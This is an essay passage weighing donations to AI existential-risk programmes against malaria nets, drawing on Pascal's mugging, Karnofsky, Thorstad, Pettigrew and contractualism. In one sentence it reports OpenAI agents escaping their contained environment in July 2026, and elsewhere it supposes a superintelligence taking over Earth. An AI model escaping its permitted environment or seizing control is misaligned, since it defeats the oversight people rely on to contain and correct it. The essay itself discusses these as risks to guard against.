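Rejecting fanaticism also has a drawback, which the philosophers Teruji Thomas and Nick Beckstead illustrate with a series of gambles. Suppose a donor can save ten people for certain. She may swap this for a 99 per cent chance of saving 100, then a 98 per cent chance of saving 1,000, and so on. Each swap multiplies the number of people by ten and cuts her chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value, so each looks like an improvement. After about 3,670 swaps, her chance of saving anyone is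 one in 10 quadrillion, the same odds that Pascal accepted. To avoid ending up there, she must either at some point turn down a chance to save ten times as many people because it lowers her odds by 1 per cent, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

One way to refuse is to limit how much value the donor places on saving more lives. Near the limit, the donor would see almost no difference between saving a trillion people and saving ten trillion, which many people could accept. Another way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a laboratory that followed this rule could run an experiment every day for a century, with a one in two million chance of destroying the world each time. It would ignore the danger of every run, although the total risk over the century would be about 1.8 per cent.

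Pascal could also have replied that another stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. Without evidence for either story, the two possibilities cancel out. This is a good answer to the mugger, who offers only his word, but a weaker one to advocates of AI-risk funding, who give reasons for thinking their programmes are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. A donor who finds those reasons worthless can dismiss the programme however many lives are at stake.

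### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to explain why a sensible donor who uses expected value would still resist the mugger. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he describes meeting people who argued that charities working against extinction must be the best ones because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He thinks they made a statistical mistake.

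His example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handled this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would be rated 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky applies the same idea to estimates of how much good a donation does. A donor starts with a prior based on experience, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* (a measure of how widely values are spread around the mean). Someone then gives her an estimate *E* whose error has standard deviation *e*. If both the prior and the error follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, then:

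adjusted estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *E*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. The formula averages the donor's prior expectation with the advocate's estimate, giving less weight to the less reliable number. Suppose the donor's experience suggests that a dollar does 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1, while an advocate estimates that his programme does 1,000 units, with an error of 1,000. The donor's prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of one in a million, so the result is about 1.001. If the advocate raises his estimate to a million and the error grows to a million with it, the result falls to about 1.000001, so a mugger who increases his offer in this way makes it less attractive.

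Even if a donor assumes a 99.99 per cent chance that the estimate is worthless, she would still value the million-unit programme at 100 units, far more than anything in her experience. Karnofsky thinks such discounts seem conservative only because people choose them without asking how rough the estimate is.

He also worries about incentives. If donors follow the highest estimate, however weak its basis, charities gain nothing by revealing details that might lower it, and nobody has a reason to pay for an investigation. He admits that he trusts these practical objections more than his formula.

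Replying in the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates but denied that bell curves suit cases like the mugger's. He noted that even in global health, some programmes save more money than they cost, so the good they do per dollar has no upper limit. The shape of the prior matters a great deal. In the table, the right-hand column assumes that one programme in 1,000 does 1,000 units of good per dollar, while the rest follow the donor's original bell curve.

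| Standard deviation of the error in an estimate of 1,000 | Adjusted estimate, bell-curve prior | Adjusted estimate if one programme in 1,000 is exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.6 |
| 300 | 1.01 | 205 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1,000 |

The bottom row shows the problem with the bell curve. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of only 100 is good evidence that the programme is exceptional, yet the donor hardly changes her mind, because her prior treats a value of 1,000 as practically impossible. Exceptional programmes do exist, such as smallpox eradication, which cost about $300 million and has since prevented tens of millions of deaths. The top row, however, supports Karnofsky. A very rough estimate adds little even for a donor who allows for exceptions, because her prior, in the right-hand column, already has an average of 2.

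Priors with many exceptional values have "fat tails", and if the tail is fat enough, the mugger's argument works again. Suppose the chance that he keeps a promise of *N* happy days shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*². The expected value of the promise is then proportional to 1/*N*, so larger promises are worth less. If the chance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*N*, the expected value is proportional to √*N*, which grows without limit. We cannot tell from experience of ordinary promises which rate is correct for enormous ones. Karnofsky replied to Ord that he found bell curves, or their logarithmic version, more reasonable for existential risk than Ord did, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them.

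Amodei added in the same discussion that expected value was fine as a goal but often misleading as a working method, because people forget their caveats once they have numbers to multiply. At the time, he saw asteroids and nuclear war as the main existential risks to take seriously. He and Karnofsky both later came to see AI as a grave danger, and Karnofsky went on to direct large grants towards reducing it. This was consistent with their caution in 2011, when they had wanted better evidence than a large number, ideally from several unrelated lines of reasoning.

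### Does a higher risk make prevention more valuable?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts expected value and counts future people in full, yet finds that the stakes may be much smaller than advocates suppose. He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Assume that every century humanity survives has the same value *v*, that every century carries the same extinction risk *r*, and that nothing of value comes after extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

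*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Survival brings the value of this century, *v*, and the expected value of everything after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. So:

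gain = *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The programme is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. A more dangerous world gives it more risk to remove, but also leaves a shorter future to save. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2 per cent risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries, so the gain is half a century in both cases.

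Removing a fixed number of percentage points of risk is worth less in a more dangerous world. A cut of 0.1 points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 1/200 of a century if it is 20 per cent. Thorstad also lets the value of a century grow as the population expands, which makes reducing risk more valuable but also makes that value fall more steeply as the assumed risk rises. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 centuries at a risk of 0.2 per cent and 4.5 centuries at 20 per cent.

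Thorstad's result lowers the stakes, but they remain large. If ten billion people live in each century, a $1 billion programme that removes a hundredth of this century's risk saves an expected 100 million lives, at $10 each. To save lives as cheaply as bednets do, it would need to remove only 1/40,000 of the risk. Thorstad says his argument does little to weaken the case for programmes that already justify their cost by protecting people alive today.

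The result is also awkward for some sceptics, because in this model a low p(doom) is not a reason to refuse the money. A person who counts future people and puts the risk at 0.1 per cent per century gets the same $10 as someone who puts it at 20 per cent, as long as both believe the programme removes a hundredth of the risk.

### If the danger passes

The answer changes if the present is unusually dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils", in which a species has acquired powerful technology but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. If *S* is the value of the safe future that follows, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is:

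*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *S*

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed *f* × *v*. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe period that follows. The table gives Thorstad's results for a programme that cuts a 20 per cent risk by a tenth. With constant risk, the gain would be 0.1 centuries.

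| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The present level of risk now matters again. If it were 2 per cent rather than 20 per cent for two centuries, and then fell to 0.01 per cent, the gain would drop from 160 centuries to about 20. Advocates who claim both that the risk is high and that the stakes are enormous therefore need to believe that the danger will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there.

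Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall sharply. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Leopold Aschenbrenner used an economic model to argue that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk fades away. Thorstad objects that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the feared risks, and that countries tend to leave the cost of global safety to one another. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Thorstad thinks it would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

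Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most for AI, which is that a well-controlled superintelligence might manage every other danger and so end the time of perils. He mentions it in a footnote, where he says it raises questions too difficult for the paper, so his doubts don't fully answer people who hold this view. That view assumes that superintelligence can both destroy humanity and keep it safe for thousands of centuries, and a sceptic who questions the first claim has no reason to accept the second without further evidence.

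Even a small chance that the danger will pass can make the programme look much more valuable to a donor. If she gives the 160-century result a 1 per cent chance and otherwise expects constant risk, the programme is worth about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times what it would be worth if she were certain of constant risk. Nearly all of this value comes from a scenario she thinks improbable. In an online discussion, Thorstad considered someone who gives the time of perils a probability of one in 100,000. If the best programmes for the far future started with an advantage of 15 orders of magnitude, they would still look ten billion times better than the alternatives. He wants to reduce that advantage further by combining several objections. A sceptic could fairly say that a case which depends on one chance in 100,000 has begun to resemble the mugger's.

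### Donors who want to be sure of helping

Some donors accept the estimates and still prefer bednets, because they would rather be sure of helping a few people than probably help nobody. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor called Evie who has $1,000 to give. She believes that work against extinction does more good on average, but that her own gift has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. She is tempted to give to a health charity instead, and to call this risk aversion.

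Greaves and colleagues point out that Evie is averse to the risk that her own money achieves nothing, which is different from being averse to risk to the world. A person who dislikes risk to the world might well want to pay for protection against catastrophe, much as a householder buys fire insurance that will probably never pay out.

Wanting to be sure of making a difference can conflict with doing what is best for the people in danger. Suppose that without a donor's help, ten people will survive if a coin lands heads and nobody will survive if it lands tails. One programme saves ten more people either way, which leaves an even chance of 20 or 10 survivors. Another saves nobody on heads and 21 people on tails, which leaves an even chance of 10 or 21. The second is plainly better for the people in danger, but a donor who strongly wants that certainty will choose the first.

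When several donors share the preference, they can also do less good as a group. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. Each man plays safe to be sure of saving lives himself, so together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives without causing any harm.

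With more donors, the loss can be much larger. Suppose each of 1,000 donors can either save five people for certain or take an independent 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. If they all play safe, they save 5,000 people. If they all gamble, almost every donor saves no one, but together they save 10,000 people on average and beat the safe total about 93 per cent of the time.

This argument is less decisive for extinction, because donations to the same programme succeed or fail together. If a million people each give $1,000 to the programme that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, there is still a 99.99 per cent chance that their combined $1 billion changes nothing. The group is more likely to succeed than any one donor, but its chance is still small. A group that wanted to be sure of making a difference could choose bednets instead without being inconsistent.

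The coin toss still applies to such a group, since the people at risk have no reason to care who gets the credit for saving them. Greaves and colleagues conclude that the preference is not purely benevolent. They do not call it wrong, and they consider whether a donor might reasonably want her own life to be meaningful. A separate question is how much risk the people affected would want others to take for them.

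Many donors who call themselves risk averse may mean that they don't trust the estimate. This is Karnofsky's objection, and the case of Rio and Renzo doesn't address it, because both men know the exact odds.

### Is the probability really tiny?

Advocates reply that AI risk is unlike Pascal's mugging because its probability is not tiny. The typical sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate put it at 0.12 per cent, over ten trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger. People don't need to assume an astronomically large future to take a danger with even that probability seriously.

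A single donation, however, is far less likely to prevent the disaster than the disaster is to happen. If $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 10,000, a gift of $1,000 lowers it by about one in 10 billion. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes with voting, which most people consider sensible even though one vote rarely decides anything. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues put an average American's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at about one in 60 million. The gift's chance of making the difference is about 170 times smaller, but still a million times greater than the mugger's.

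The comparison shows that the size of a gift should not determine whether it is reasonable. Under a rule that ignored every chance below one in a billion, a foundation could reasonably give $1 billion to the programme, but a million people who gave $1,000 each would all be foolish, even though their money would pay for the same work. It makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole, and one in 10,000 is not a negligible chance. Roughly one American in 8,500 dies on the road each year, and most people consider that risk high enough to justify wearing a seat belt.

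However, the voter knows that votes decide elections and can check past margins. There is no comparable record linking spending on AI safety to the probability of extinction. The one-in-10-billion figure is no more reliable than the claim that the whole programme lowers the risk by one in 10,000, so a high p(doom) supports the gift only if the programme removes a reasonable share of the danger.

An advocate who cannot defend that share may argue instead that the future is so large that even a minute effect would be enough. The reply about probability then no longer protects the argument. With Bostrom's most conservative figure of 10 quadrillion future lives, a $1,000 gift does as much expected good as spending the money on bednets if it has a one in 40 quadrillion chance of preventing extinction, which is a smaller chance than Pascal gave the mugger.

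## What can be done in the name of people who cannot be consulted?

Nearly all the people in futures of that size do not exist yet. They cannot tell a donor whether they want help or complain if it fails, and nobody has chosen the donor to act for them. Philosophers also disagree about whether people who may never exist have any claim to help. A sceptic can accept the probabilities in the case for AI-risk funding and still be uneasy about any of these problems, and solving one does not solve the others.

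### How would donors learn that their money had failed?

*Thoughts on Existential Risk* (2018) is a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who was earning money to give away and had long supported charities for the world's poor. He accepts that future people matter and that there could be an enormous number of them. But he doubts that people can make progress on a problem without good evidence of whether their work is helping, and he thinks the lack of such evidence is the weakest point in the case for spending on existential risk.

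His claim is consistent with the arithmetic. Suppose the $1 billion programme, if it works, lowers the probability of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 99.01 per cent if the programme works and 99 per cent if it does nothing, so surviving the century raises the odds that it worked by about one part in 10,000. Extinction, which would leave no one to do the calculation, would lower those odds by only 1 per cent.

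Malaria charities get far better information about their results than funders trying to prevent extinction do. In trials in several African countries, researchers gave insecticide-treated nets to some communities before others, and deaths among young children were about a sixth lower in the communities that had them. GiveWell also compares the results of its grants for nets with its forecasts. Nobody can make these comparisons for extinction, because there is only one Earth to observe. Even the year-2000 bug allowed a rough comparison between countries that had prepared well and those that had not.

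AI-risk programmes can measure smaller things. Engineers can test whether a new safeguard would have kept OpenAI's agents inside the environment they escaped from in July 2026, and a donor can ask a research group to say in advance what results would make it stop. Checks like these can expose bad work, but they cannot show how much a good safeguard lowers the risk of extinction, because that depends on what future systems will be able to do. Kaufman later went to work detecting new pathogens, a part of the field where researchers can at least practise on ordinary viruses.

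Missing feedback is more worrying when a programme could do harm. In Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew points to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them, which creates a risk that one escapes. He suggests that AI safety researchers who imagine terrible uses of the technology might likewise produce blueprints for them. A donor who funded such work could therefore increase the risk without ever finding out.

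### Who appointed the donors?

Nobody elected the donors who pay for malaria nets or those who fund existential-risk work, but a mother in Congo can refuse a net, tell a health worker that it arrived torn, or complain to a journalist about the charity that sent it. Future people can do none of this, and the "humanity" that advocates hope to protect has no office that could correct a foundation that misjudged its interests.

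How much it matters that people cannot be consulted depends on how the money is used. Donors need no special authority to spend their own money on research that harms nobody. They need much more authority to lobby for a ban that would delay new medicines, or to build a dangerous AI system because they expect someone less careful to build it otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor drew a similar distinction when they objected to governments acting on forecasts of doom, but not to private donors doing so.

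Kaufman argues for helping future people because he thinks most decisions today are unfair to them. In his view, they lose out because they are not around to argue for themselves, much as the world's poorest people lose out partly because they are far from anyone with money or power. This is a good reason for somebody to speak up for future people, but it does not show who should.

Some governments have appointed commissioners to represent future generations. A 2015 law created one in Wales, who advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them if they give reasons. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The planning inspector recommended building it, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford,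 rejected it in 2019. He cited the cost as well as the damage to the environment, so it is hard to know how much difference Howe made. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 but let it lapse after one term.

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and other researchers in Japan have tried another approach, called Future Design, in which living people play the part of future ones. In an experiment published in 2017, groups of three chose between a larger payment for themselves and a smaller one that left more money for the groups after them. The smaller payment was the choice of 28 per cent of groups when nobody had a special role, and 60 per cent when one member had to negotiate for the later groups. In the town of Yahaba, officials asked some residents to make plans as if they were living in 2060, and these residents gave more weight to difficult long-term projects than residents who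 planned as themselves.

The experiments show that people become more generous to later generations when someone is given the job of speaking for those generations. They do not show what people in 2060 will want, since everyone involved was guessing. The method is also poorly suited to questions about extinction. Anyone who plays a citizen of 2200 has to assume that there are citizens in 2200, and will naturally want people today to do whatever it takes to make sure of that. The role therefore does not help living people decide how much they should give up, which is what the dispute is about.

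Advocates can reply that infants cannot be consulted either. According to GiveWell's *Looking Ahead to the Next Generation of Malaria Tools*, African children under five account for about 70 per cent of the world's malaria deaths, so most of the people whose lives bed nets save are too young to consent. Adults protect them anyway, because it is safe to assume that a child would rather live. It seems just as safe to assume that people born in 2100 will not want to die in a plague. A donor who claims to know whether they would want to settle other planets or share the world with digital minds is making a much less safe assumption.

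Trustees also act without consent. The law lets them manage money for unborn grandchildren, and nobody objects. But a trustee has to follow written terms and keep accounts, and a court can remove one who abuses the position. A foundation that works for humanity writes its own terms, and nobody can sue it on humanity's behalf. Donors therefore don't need consent either, but they lack most of the checks that make trustees acceptable. A foundation could supply some of these checks itself, for example by publishing the reasons for its grants and paying sceptics to audit them.

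### How much risk would future people accept?

Someone who acts for others also has to decide how much risk to take on their behalf. In the previous section, a dislike of risk to the world was a reason to pay for protection against extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that it may instead be a reason to hasten extinction.

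He starts with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50, but many people would think it reasonable of her to choose the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows this. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is:

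worst outcome + *R*(*p*) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of the best outcome, and *R* describes the chooser's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A moderately cautious person might have *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, which turns a probability of 0.5 into a weight of about 0.35. The second reserve is then worth only 35 birds to Sheila, so she chooses the first.

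Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures. He measures their value in years of superbly happy human life, and treats a year of the worst suffering as being as bad as a superbly happy year is good. The last column shows the weight that someone with the attitude *p*^1.5 would give each future.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness for 10 billion people at a time | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
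| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| A billion years of misery, perhaps as slaves of a small elite | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as probable as the miserable one, but the cautious chooser gives the miserable one nearly five times as much weight. Humanity's survival then has a negative value overall, while extinction has a value close to zero. A charity that prevents extinction makes both long futures slightly more probable, so by this measure it does harm. The cautious chooser should instead support Pettigrew's imaginary Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity.

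He then argues that donors who enjoy risk should do the same. Imagine a woman leading a party of eight hikers, all roped together, who must decide at once whether to attempt a dangerous stretch below the summit. If she falls, she will take the others with her. All eight care equally about reaching the top and avoiding injury, but five would take the risk and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the wishes of the cautious. His full argument has four premises:

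1. The right choice is the one that the correct theory of decisions recommends, when it uses the correct account of what is good.
2. Buchak's theory is the correct one.
3. When a choice could harm other people, the chooser should use their attitudes to risk, and give extra weight to the more cautious among them.
4. Most people are cautious, future people probably will be too, and on the figures above a sufficiently cautious chooser would hasten extinction.

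Pettigrew does not ask anyone to act on the conclusion. He admits he does not know what to make of it, and many readers will take it as proof that one of the premises is false.

The result hardly depends on the present risk of extinction or on how much a donation changes it, but it is sensitive to the chance of a long miserable future, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance were one in 25 million instead of one in 10 million, the same cautious chooser would donate to prevent extinction. Pettigrew finds that the result can also reverse if the happy future is worth more than about 2.5 times what he assumed, perhaps because of its art and science, though a slightly more cautious chooser would switch only if it were worth more than eight times as much.

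Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that anyone who fears a miserable future can work against it directly, such as by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. For a given cut in the chance of misery, it is better to make a good future more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that peaceful extinction is possible. Even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement concedes that his plan would need everyone on Earth to comply. Other routes include war and engineered disease, which could leave survivors in the kind of world the donor wanted to avoid.

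Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also offer a simpler explanation of the hikers. The leader should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their agreement. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. They see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk except when acting as their legal proxy or elected representative. A donor is neither, so the lack of a mandate that troubled the sceptic also gives the donor a reason to reject Pettigrew's conclusion. The duty not to put people in serious danger without asking remains, but it weighs more heavily on a company that builds powerful AI than on someone who pays for safety research.

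Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, raises a more technical objection. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each possible future and then applies caution to the totals. Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to require the opposite order, assessing how good a gamble is for each person, given their own attitude to risk, before combining the results. Mogensen shows the difference with a 100-ticket lottery that decides what two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, receive.

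| Ticket drawn | Option A: Afryea | Option A: Beom-seok | Option B: Afryea | Option B: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1m | $0 | $1m | $0 |
| 90–99 | $5m | $1m | $1m | $5m |
| 100 | $0 | $1m | $1m | $0 |

If Afryea and Beom-seok have attitudes to risk that many people share, both would choose option B, which gives Afryea $1 million for certain and Beom-seok a 10 per cent chance of $5 million in place of an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, the two options pay the same two sums, differing only in who receives which, so they are equal under any method that considers only totals. Someone who chooses for them and respects their attitudes has to consider each person separately. That is impossible for people who would exist if humanity survived but not if it went extinct, because they would have no level of welfare under extinction. Mogensen concludes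 that respect for other people's attitudes to risk may have no bearing on the distant future.

### Adding up lives or comparing claims

Pettigrew and most advocates of AI-risk funding assume that benefits to different people can be added together. Contractualism, the moral theory that an act is right if it can be justified to each affected person individually, mostly rejects this. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who developed its best-known version, gives the example of a technician suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. The only way to free him is to cut off the broadcast for ten minutes. If enough people are watching, their combined annoyance might outweigh his pain, but no single viewer has a complaint that compares with his. Scanlon concludes that the technician should get help however many people are watching.

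*If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023), which the philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applies Scanlon's idea to charity by extending it from harms to chances of harm. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes malaria nets. Suppose Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance, and a rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average and helping Amy only half a life, but Amy has by far the strongest individual claim, so the rescuer should probably help her. Work against extinction resembles helping the 200, because it gives each of a vast number of people a tiny reduction in risk, whereas malaria nets give fewer people a much larger one.

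The essay measures people's claims by how much their prospects improve before anyone knows the outcome. This can justify a vaccination programme that is in everyone's interest beforehand, even though the vaccine will seriously harm a few of the millions who take it. Scanlon himself looks at how people fare in the end, but the philosopher Emma Curran has argued that his approach also favours helping the present poor.

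Applying the argument to the $1 billion programme requires an estimate of what the same money would do against malaria. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each. An older GiveWell average for the foundation was $5,500. A round $5,000 is therefore fair, and slightly less favourable to nets than the $4,000 used in earlier sections. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives, though it would take several years to spend well, since Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the foundation's shortfall for 2026 at only about $200 million.

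The Congo grant also gives a rough idea of how much each child benefits. By GiveWell's estimate, it pays for about 46 million nets that nobody would otherwise distribute. Suppose that each net protects two people, that a fifth of them are under five, and that young children account for 70 per cent of the deaths averted. A young child's risk of dying then falls by about 1 in 400. That risk is high to begin with. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that 8.4 per cent of children in the country die before their fifth birthday and that malaria contributes to more than half of those deaths.

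If the AI programme does what its backers claim, it will save an expected 800,000 of the people now alive, four times as many as the nets. But it lowers each person's risk by only 1 in 10,000, so a young child gains about 25 times as much from the nets as anyone gains from the programme. Adding up lives therefore favours the programme, while comparing individual claims, as a contractualist does, favours the nets. A contractualist who chooses the nets is not necessarily showing the numbness to large numbers that psychologists have found in experiments. She may have added up the lives correctly and decided that the total should not settle the choice.

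The essay concedes that AI could be an exception among extinction threats. If the danger is near and probable enough, and money reduces it enough, contractualism favours the AI programme too. To match the 1-in-400 gain that the nets give a child, the programme would have to lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, for example by cutting a 25 per cent risk by a hundredth. The worried group's median estimate of the risk was 25 per cent when the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate began. Fischer and his co-author doubt that most people would put the risk and the effect of the money so high.

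The size of the harm matters as well as its probability. According to the essay, someone whose chance of being tortured for 50 years would fall by 1 in 10,000 might have a stronger claim than someone whose chance of dying would fall by 1 in 10. A donor who feared that a hostile AI would keep people alive to suffer could therefore reach a different answer, though the essay describes such outcomes as very improbable.

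### What the cure for Mary costs

A reader of the essay offered a counterexample. Mary has a rare disease that will certainly kill her, and curing it would cost $1 billion, or about $3 from every American. Nobody's claim to keep $3 compares with her claim to live, so contractualism seems to require the cure. It also seems to rank the cure above the nets, because Mary gains far more than any one child does. The reader thought this absurd, and objected that the theory turns a well-known bias in favour of identifiable victims into a moral principle.

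| Use of $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Typical fall in risk for those it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for Mary | 1 | 100% |
| Malaria nets | 200,000 | About 1 in 400 |
| The AI programme | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Ranking by individual claims reverses the ranking by lives saved. The problem arises even when an intervention is almost sure to work. Another reader imagined two missiles, one certain to kill a man called Bob in an empty field and the other certain to kill 1,000 people somewhere in the world's large cities. If a defender can stop only one, the theory favours saving Bob, because each city-dweller's chance of being hit is tiny. Malaria nets are a real example, since a large distribution will almost certainly save many lives, but nobody can say whose.

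One fix is to let similar claims add up and ignore only those that are trivial by comparison, so that deaths count against deaths but never against ice creams. Fischer welcomed this suggestion. But it is hard to say how similar two chances of death have to be. If any chance of death can count against any other, the nets beat Mary's cure, but the AI programme beats the nets by 800,000 lives to 200,000. A limit on how far apart the chances may be would not put the nets first. Mary gains 400 times as much as a child gains from the nets, but that child gains only 25 times as much as each person gains from the AI programme. Any limit loose enough to let the children's claims add up against Mary's also lets the claims of 8 billion people add up against the children's. Nets would beat a programme that lowered the risk by less than 0.0025 percentage points, but simple addition gives that answer too.

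Fischer also replies that we should compare only the options a philanthropist takes seriously, and nobody is proposing to spend $1 billion on Mary. This works for her case, but the same problem arises with treatments that hospitals do offer, which save one known patient at a cost of about a million dollars. He considers this a bad problem for contractualism but not a fatal one, because every moral theory has some implications he finds horrifying and he prefers to rely on several at once. He concludes only that anyone who gives contractualism some weight should probably not put all their money into existential risk. That is a reasonable case for dividing a budget, though it leaves open how large each share should be.

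The answer may also change with the size of the gift. A $5,000 contribution to the AI programme lowers each person's risk by about 1 in 2 billion, whereas $5,000 spent on nets still lowers the risk of each child it reaches by about 1 in 400. A contractualist who ignores very weak claims therefore has the same problem as a donor who ignores small probabilities, and also has to judge the money as a whole rather than each gift separately.

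### People who may never exist

Contractualism makes more difference when the beneficiaries are future people. It is almost impossible to say which individuals a policy will help, because the policy changes who exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Suppose governments fail to regulate AI, and in 2200 a permanent dictatorship uses it to control everyone. If governments had regulated it, people would have met different partners and had children at different times, so after a few generations none of the dictatorship's subjects would have been born. If their lives are still worth living, they cannot say that the failure made them worse off. Most people still feel that the governments did something wrong.

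The problem also affects Pettigrew's advice to adopt the risk attitudes of the people one chooses for. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Under Pettigrew's rule, either choice turns out to be wrong, because she should have waited by the cautious child's standards and had a child earlier by the risk-loving child's.

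*If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that possible people have claims, but extremely weak ones. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, which makes 700 quadrillion possible combinations for a single couple. The chance that any particular future person will exist is therefore minute, and contractualism forbids adding their claims together. On its own, this argument would also excuse burying toxic waste that will poison a town in 200 years. A contractualist can avoid this conclusion by giving the claim to whoever turns out to live in the town, since somebody almost certainly will. But this solution does not work for extinction, because nobody would live there afterwards.

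Some people think that those who never exist lose nothing, and that only existing people, or those who will exist anyway, have moral claims. Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, defines a family of such views as those implying that, other things being equal, people are permitted but not required to create someone who would have a good life. Anyone who holds such a view can still want to prevent the deaths of everybody alive, so a case for some AI-risk funding remains, as the first section showed.

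The view that only harm to particular people matters has difficulties of its own. Suppose a couple can have a child now whose life will be short but happy, or wait a few months and have a different child whose life will be long and happy. On this view they have no reason to wait, which few people would accept. A defender might say that couples are free to remain childless, but must choose the happier child if they have one. But suppose another couple has the first child and later decides against having the second. If they did wrong, people sometimes have a duty to create happy children. If they did not, it is odd to blame the couple who refused to wait, since both families end up the same. Thornley argues that every version of the view leads to a similar dilemma, and takes this as a reason to do more to prevent extinction this century.

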